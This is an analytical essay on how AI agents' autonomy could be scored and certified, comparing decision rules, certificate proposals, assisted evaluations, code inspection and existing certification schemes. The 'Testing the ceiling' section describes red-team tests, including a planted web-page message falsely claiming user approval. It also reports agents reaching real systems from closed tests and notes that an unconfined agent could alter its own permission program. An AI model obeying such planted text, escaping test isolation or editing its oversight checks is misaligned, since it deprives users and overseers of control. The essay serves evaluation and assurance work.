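A good argument for a single label is that it makes decisions easier. A reviewer has to approve or reject a whole deployment, and a manager with fifty agents to consider won't study fifty profiles. Huang and colleagues report that military users needed an easy way to explain autonomy requirements to decision makers.

But a label doesn't have to come from a total. A company can write a rule that goes from the separate scores straight to a decision, much as ExxonMobil's procedure turns a capability rating and a judgement of risk into one level of permission. A simple rule for the coding agent might be:

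1. If the task or the environment is beyond what the agent has shown it can handle, don't assign the job.
2. Otherwise, if the consequences score is 6 or more, a person must approve each command.
3. Otherwise, the agent may work unattended.

The table applies the rule to four requests to let the agent work alone, assuming the agent can handle all of them. The scores are again invented.

| Job | Task | Environment | Human independence | Consequences | Total | Decision |
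|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the library in a disposable copy | 5 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 19 | Unattended |
| Correct a spelling mistake in the live repository | 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 21 | Needs an approver |
| Rewrite the whole program in a disposable copy | 9 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 23 | Unattended |
| Upgrade the library in the live repository | 5 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 25 | Needs an approver |

No cut-off on the total score would produce these decisions. A cut-off high enough to allow the harmless rewrite, which scores 23, would also allow the agent to correct spelling with access to live passwords and nobody watching, which scores 21.

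The rule compares each score with a threshold on the same scale and never adds scores together. Only the order of the levels matters, so renumbering them in the same order doesn't change the result if the thresholds are renumbered to match. The rule still gives managers a label of two or three words.

Choosing a threshold is a judgement, as is choosing weights. Krisper warns that a small change near a boundary can have large effects, such as halving the development effort for a car part when its safety grade drops by one step. Similarly, an agent whose consequences score drops from 6 to 5 would lose its approver. But the company can check that threshold against its record of accidents and near misses without changing the rest of the rule. With a weighted total, changing one weight could alter the decision on every agent.

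## Could a third party certify an agent's level?

A company can check its threshold for unattended work against its own record of accidents. A customer who buys an agent from another company has no such record, and may not want to take the developer's word for how independently the agent acts. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that an outside body would issue. It would give the highest of their five user-role levels at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment.

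### From autonomy case to certificate

The proposed procedure has five steps:

1. The developer picks a level and writes an autonomy case, which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at that level and no higher.
2. The developer gives the certifier the case and a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing.
3. The certifier runs private evaluations to find out whether the agent meets the objectives in the case.
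4. If it does, the certifier issues the certificate. If it doesn't, the developer can revise the agent, the case or both, and submit them again.
5. The developer repeats the procedure whenever the agent's technical specifications or its environment change, though the certifier may be able to approve minor updates faster.

An autonomy case is modeled on a safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a given setting. Both consist of objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a statement of where they apply. For a research agent at level 3, the objective might be that the agent always shows its plan and waits for comments. The developer could argue that the software won't start a search until the user replies, and attach test logs as evidence.

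The certificate would be stored in the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Someone who combines several agents could then avoid a team made up entirely of level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions, or of level 5 agents, which might communicate so little that nobody could steer or debug them. Feng and colleagues also expect certificates to guide testing. Evaluators might focus on long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and on how agents ask for feedback at levels 2 and 3.

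A certificate that an agent behaves at "no higher" than a given level is more informative to a customer the lower that level is. Level 5 is the highest level, so every agent behaves at level 5 or below, and a level 5 certificate rules nothing out.

### An environment but no class of task

The user-role level alone doesn't distinguish an unsupervised calculator from an agent that rewrites a payroll system. A certificate would partly fix this by naming the environment and listing the model, prompts and tools, which largely determine what the agent can do, although it wouldn't grade any of them.

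However, the certificate does not specify which kinds of task it covers. If a certifier approved a coding agent for level 4 in a company's repository, the certificate would apply equally to correcting a spelling mistake and to rewriting the payroll system. The environment suggests some of the likely tasks, and Feng and colleagues note that moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may create new tasks to delegate. But a reader would still have to guess which tasks the certifier had tested.

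Huang and colleagues suggested using graded environments to certify robots for particular rescue operations. They started with what an emergency team needs to know about a disaster site, such as whether it can reach the victims, whether there is hazardous material and whether the structure is stable. NIST was already developing test arenas with adjustable difficulty for these robots. Such a certificate would cover the job and the surroundings but not necessarily how much the operator does, so a robot steered by remote control throughout could presumably pass.

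For a coding agent, the equivalent of an arena would be a repository in which the certifier can adjust how often other people's files change. The certificate could then give the hardest setting at which the agent passed. In 2007, Huang and colleagues proposed something similar as future work, using simulators in which a tester would adjust traffic or the slope of hills, script missions of different complexity, and vary the amount of human interaction. They also thought a database of classified tasks might be worth building, so that someone with a new job could look up a suitable vehicle.

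*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026), a more recent proposal, comes closer to naming the task. It describes a "Trust Certificate" that lists the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and its autonomy level, from L0 to L3. In the paper's example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag suspicious transactions, file reports and pass cases to a person, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. It works at L2, so it acts alone within its limits and refers a case to someone when its confidence is low.

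| | Autonomy certificate | ALFUS suggestion for rescue robots | Trust Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Not named | Particular rescue operations | Permitted actions |
| Environment | Named but not graded | Graded by difficulty | Subjects and regulations, not graded by difficulty |
| Autonomy | Highest of five user-role levels | No level | L0 to L3 |

The longer a certificate is, the more its issuer has to test. Tuan and Sanyal want the tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements. In their pilot, a language model wrote 1,800 test scenarios for financial, insurance and healthcare agents in the United States and Vietnam, and they checked these against a list of 125 requirements. Their method, which gives the model a structured description of the industry and its rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements on average. A common method based on imaginary customers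 covered 33.1%, but even the higher figure is only about half of what a certificate would require. They also planted 25 faults in agents. In the main pilot, the tests from their method exposed 40% of the faults on average, and those from the best alternative exposed 57%.

The rule for passing an agent also has a gap. An agent with a pass rate of at least 95% gets approval, and one between 80% and 95% needs a manual review first. But the certificate also contains rules that the agent must never break, such as not telling a customer that the bank has reported them. An agent could break that rule in 5 tests out of 100, pass the other 95 and still get approval. To enforce such a rule, a certifier would have to reject any agent that broke it even once, whatever its overall pass rate.

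### What an assisted evaluation measures

Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues object that a benchmark score can't show how much an agent involves its user, and propose an assisted evaluation instead. The agent works through a set of tasks with a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent, and the evaluator looks for the least help with which the agent reaches a pass mark:

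1. The agent first works alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it is a level 5 agent.
2. If it fails, the user adds the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approving and rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the user adds the feedback typical of level 3, and so on down the scale, keeping a record of the help given in each round.
3. When the agent passes, the evaluator reads its level from that record.

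The invented results below are for two agents, with a pass mark of 80%. Each agent appears twice because a developer could release it with different controls.

| Agent | Score alone | Score with approvals | Level from the test | How the developer releases it | Level it behaves at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 83% | Not needed | 5 | User must approve every step | Probably 1 |
| P | 83% | Not needed | 5 | User can only watch or switch it off | 5 |
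| Q | 60% | 82% | 4 | User approves consequential actions | 4 |
| Q | 60% | 82% | 4 | User can only watch or switch it off | 5 |

The test gives Agent P level 5 even if its developer makes it ask permission for everything. The test measures how little help the agent needs, which is a form of capability, while the certificate concerns how much human involvement the design requires. This kind of test therefore can't show that an agent stays at or below its certified level. This is awkward for Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as a design choice and criticise benchmarks for measuring something else.

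The test is still worth running because it is useful to compare the two levels. In the last row, agent Q needs approvals to pass but ships without them. A level 5 certificate would be accurate, but customers would get an agent that fails 40% of its tasks. A certifier could refuse to approve any agent whose certified level is higher than its level in the test, much as ExxonMobil limits permission by capability.

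The test level also depends on the kind of help the agent lacked. Suppose Q failed most of its tasks because it couldn't log in to certain databases, and passed once the user supplied the passwords. If the developer put those passwords in the agent's settings beforehand, Q might score 82% alone and rise to level 5 without being any better at its work. Only its equipment, or arguably its environment, would have changed, so a certifier would need to fix both before the first round.

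The pass mark matters just as much. Agent P would no longer reach level 5 if the mark were 85%, and agent Q would reach it if the mark were 60%. Chance can also decide the result when an agent's true success rate is close to the mark. If P's true rate is 83% and the test has 100 independent tasks, P will score below 80% about one time in six.

An agent at level 1 has to go through five rounds, which is expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to end up. If the agent passes, it gets less help in the next round, and if it fails, it gets more. This shortcut works only if more help never makes the result worse. But Feng and colleagues argue elsewhere that users may introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to understand. For example, an agent might score 83% alone, 76% with a user who rejects some correct steps, and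 81% with a user who also gives detailed feedback. An evaluator who first tested it alone would rate it level 5. One who started at level 4 would see it fail, add help, see it pass, and rate it level 3.

### Testing the ceiling

To certify that an agent operates at a given level and "no higher", a certifier would have to try to make it exceed that level. For an agent that must ask before spending money, the certifier could set up purchases that look urgent, leave an approval request unanswered, or plant a message on a web page claiming the user has already agreed. The certifier would then measure how often the agent spends money without permission.

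Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the agent asks permission in all 300 of 300 independent trials, the certifier can be 95% confident that it skips the request in no more than about 1% of similar cases:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

A customer whose agent makes 2,000 purchases a month could then still see up to about 20 unapproved ones. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the certifier would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Either limit applies only to cases like those in the test, which an attacker has every reason to avoid.

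These trials are also risky because they encourage an agent to break its limits. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents had reached real systems from tests meant to be closed. A certifier can isolate the agent more strictly, for example by replacing the internet with a few imitation websites. But the certificate applies to a named environment, and each restriction makes the test less like that environment.

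A certifier can more easily check a ceiling that ordinary software enforces. If the payment program refuses any order without a code from the user's phone, the certifier can examine that program, and the agent's good behaviour matters much less. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale of this sort, separate from the question of which actions an agent may take part in. At A0 an agent only observes, and at A1 it only analyses or proposes. At A2 it can carry out a consequential action only after the required approval, at A3 it can act alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate limited authority to other agents.

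The user-role levels are harder to enforce this way. Software can block an action until someone approves it, but it can't easily make an agent ask sensible questions about the user's preferences, and those questions distinguish level 3 from level 4.

A certificate would also have to name its scale, because the same arrangement gets different numbers:

| Arrangement | User-role levels | Trust Certificate | Continuous authorization |
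|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve every action | Probably 1 | L0 | A2 |
| The agent acts alone within set limits | 4 or 5 | L2 or L3 | A3 |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* makes no claim that its levels are universal.

### Reading the code

A certifier could avoid the risk of running an agent by reading the software around its model. Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems of one or more agents. They scored five attributes, each at three levels. Two concern the agent's possible impact and three concern oversight.

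| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications at the higher level | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Runs any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host computer | Internet and host computer | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible but finite | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
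| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Much of the scoring depends on particular settings. In AutoGen, for example, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input always, never, or only when it is about to finish. Another determines whether the code it writes runs in a container, a partly isolated area of the computer. Three researchers scored the applications and then agreed on the results in the table.

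The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The overall figure was 0.64. Agreement was good for human involvement, which supports the claim that evaluators can grade the user's part fairly consistently. It was nearly as good for the environment, but only because raters judged how tightly the developer had confined the agent, not how difficult the surroundings made its work. The raters agreed least about actions, since developers can add their own tools or a second framework that the reviewer also has to read. All these figures are rough because they come from only ten applications.

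Even the setting for human input can be hard to interpret. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one agent requires human input and the agents that carry out the work don't. They give Dream Team the highest level of autonomy for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest, although their own guide assigns mixed settings to the middle level. The reason may be that the person is the main source of input in one and only a fallback in the other. They also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

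The attributes also depend on one another. An agent that runs its code directly on the host computer may be able to alter that computer, including the program that makes it ask for permission. One application, Composio, consistently overrode AutoGen's default and ran its agents' code outside the container. A certifier should therefore trust an approval setting less if the environment is unconfined. Cihon and colleagues suggest that later versions of their levels reflect such dependencies.

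Code inspection takes few resources and could cover many agents, but it misses what happens only when an agent is in use. Cihon and colleagues list unexpected behaviour, adjustments to the user's replies, reliance on outside data and the effects of the agent's actions on its surroundings. They also leave the specificity of the agent's goals for later work, so their method doesn't score the task. Feng and colleagues accept the method as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the agent and user interact. That objection is decisive for distinguishing level 3 from level 4, but it is weaker for a ceiling that software enforces, because the main question there is whether the agent can get past the block.

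### Agents that keep changing

A certificate for a rescue robot might last for years, but an AI agent's developer may rewrite its prompts every week and switch to a new model every few months. Either change would alter the specifications on an autonomy certificate. Under Tuan and Sanyal's stricter rules, any change to the agent's code, its model or the formal description of its industry would invalidate the certificate.

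Small changes can affect how well an agent performs. Tuan and Sanyal had an agent check a Vietnamese bank's new customers against sanctions lists, alongside the bank's normal process. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list. Simulated tests then revealed a faulty setting that removed the accent marks from Vietnamese names. A certifier who had tested the agent only on English names would probably have missed this fault.

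But a strict rule would require a lot of testing. Suppose a developer changes its prompts 52 times and its model 6 times in a year, and each evaluation has up to five rounds of 100 tasks. Renewing after every change would take up to 29,000 task attempts (58 × 500), while quarterly evaluations would take up to 2,000. With quarterly evaluations, though, customers would spend most of the year using versions that nobody outside the company had examined.

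A certifier could save effort by treating the two kinds of evidence differently. The agent's test level depends directly on its model, so a new model requires a new assisted evaluation. A ceiling enforced by a separate payment program depends mostly on that program, and changing the prompt wouldn't affect it. The certifier would still have to repeat some attempts to get past the block, since a more capable model might find a way that the old one missed.

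### Who certifies agents now

Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profit organisations such as METR, or private companies could issue autonomy certificates. Private companies have been the first to certify agents, though mostly for security and reliability.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. According to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised to work with it, the standard covers six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. None of these is a level of autonomy. AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificates, Schellman collects the audit evidence, and testing continues every quarter.

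The software company UiPath announced in 2026 that it had obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for a suite of AI products after tests on more than 2,000 risk scenarios. The announcement describes checks on data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and error prevention. "Operational boundaries" comes closest to autonomy, but a customer can't tell from the announcement whether a person has to approve the agents' actions. A single level would also be a poor fit for the whole suite, because its products may give their users different roles.

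The certifier's independence is also a concern. Schellman's accreditation for ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, comes from a separate board. For AIUC-1, AIUC itself accredits the auditors, according to Sensiba (2026), one of the firms it has accredited. AIUC also created the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It offers insurance for agents too, which might make it more careful, since an insurer loses money when an agent it covers does damage. UiPath helped to shape the standard as a founding technical contributor.

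The accounting profession may add some outside scrutiny. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has partnered with AIUC on a certification. The two describe it as an independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Auditors are still scarce, and Sensiba said in November 2026 that it was one of only a few accredited firms.

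Some schemes do consider autonomy. Agent Certified, a small commercial scheme, includes an "Autonomy Envelope" as one of its seven certification dimensions. The scheme scores agents that can take at least some actions without explicit human approval. An autonomy score could help a buyer, but it doesn't necessarily indicate the highest level at which the agent is allowed to work.

Public bodies have focused on other issues. NIST, which sponsored the ALFUS working group, began an Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that, according to Tuan and Sanyal, targets identity, security and interoperability. Vietnam has gone further by requiring checks before deployment. Its AI law, in force since March 2026, classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, and companies have until September 2027 to comply. Tuan and Sanyal point out that aviation, medical devices and cars have long had standards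 for verifying software before use, but AI agents in regulated industries have no equivalent.

An auditor could add a user-role level to an existing scheme. Sensiba describes AIUC-1 audits as a review of an agent's production code, configuration and logs, combined with thousands of adversarial prompts. The auditor could check the code for an approval step, the configuration to see whether the customer has turned it on, and the logs to see whether the agent has ever acted without it. For a product like Claude Code, whose user can move between levels 1 and 4 during a job, the auditor would have to certify level 4 unless the customer had locked the agent to a lower level. The auditor would also need to record which tasks the logs covered, because logs of approved spelling corrections are poor evidence of how the agent handles payroll.
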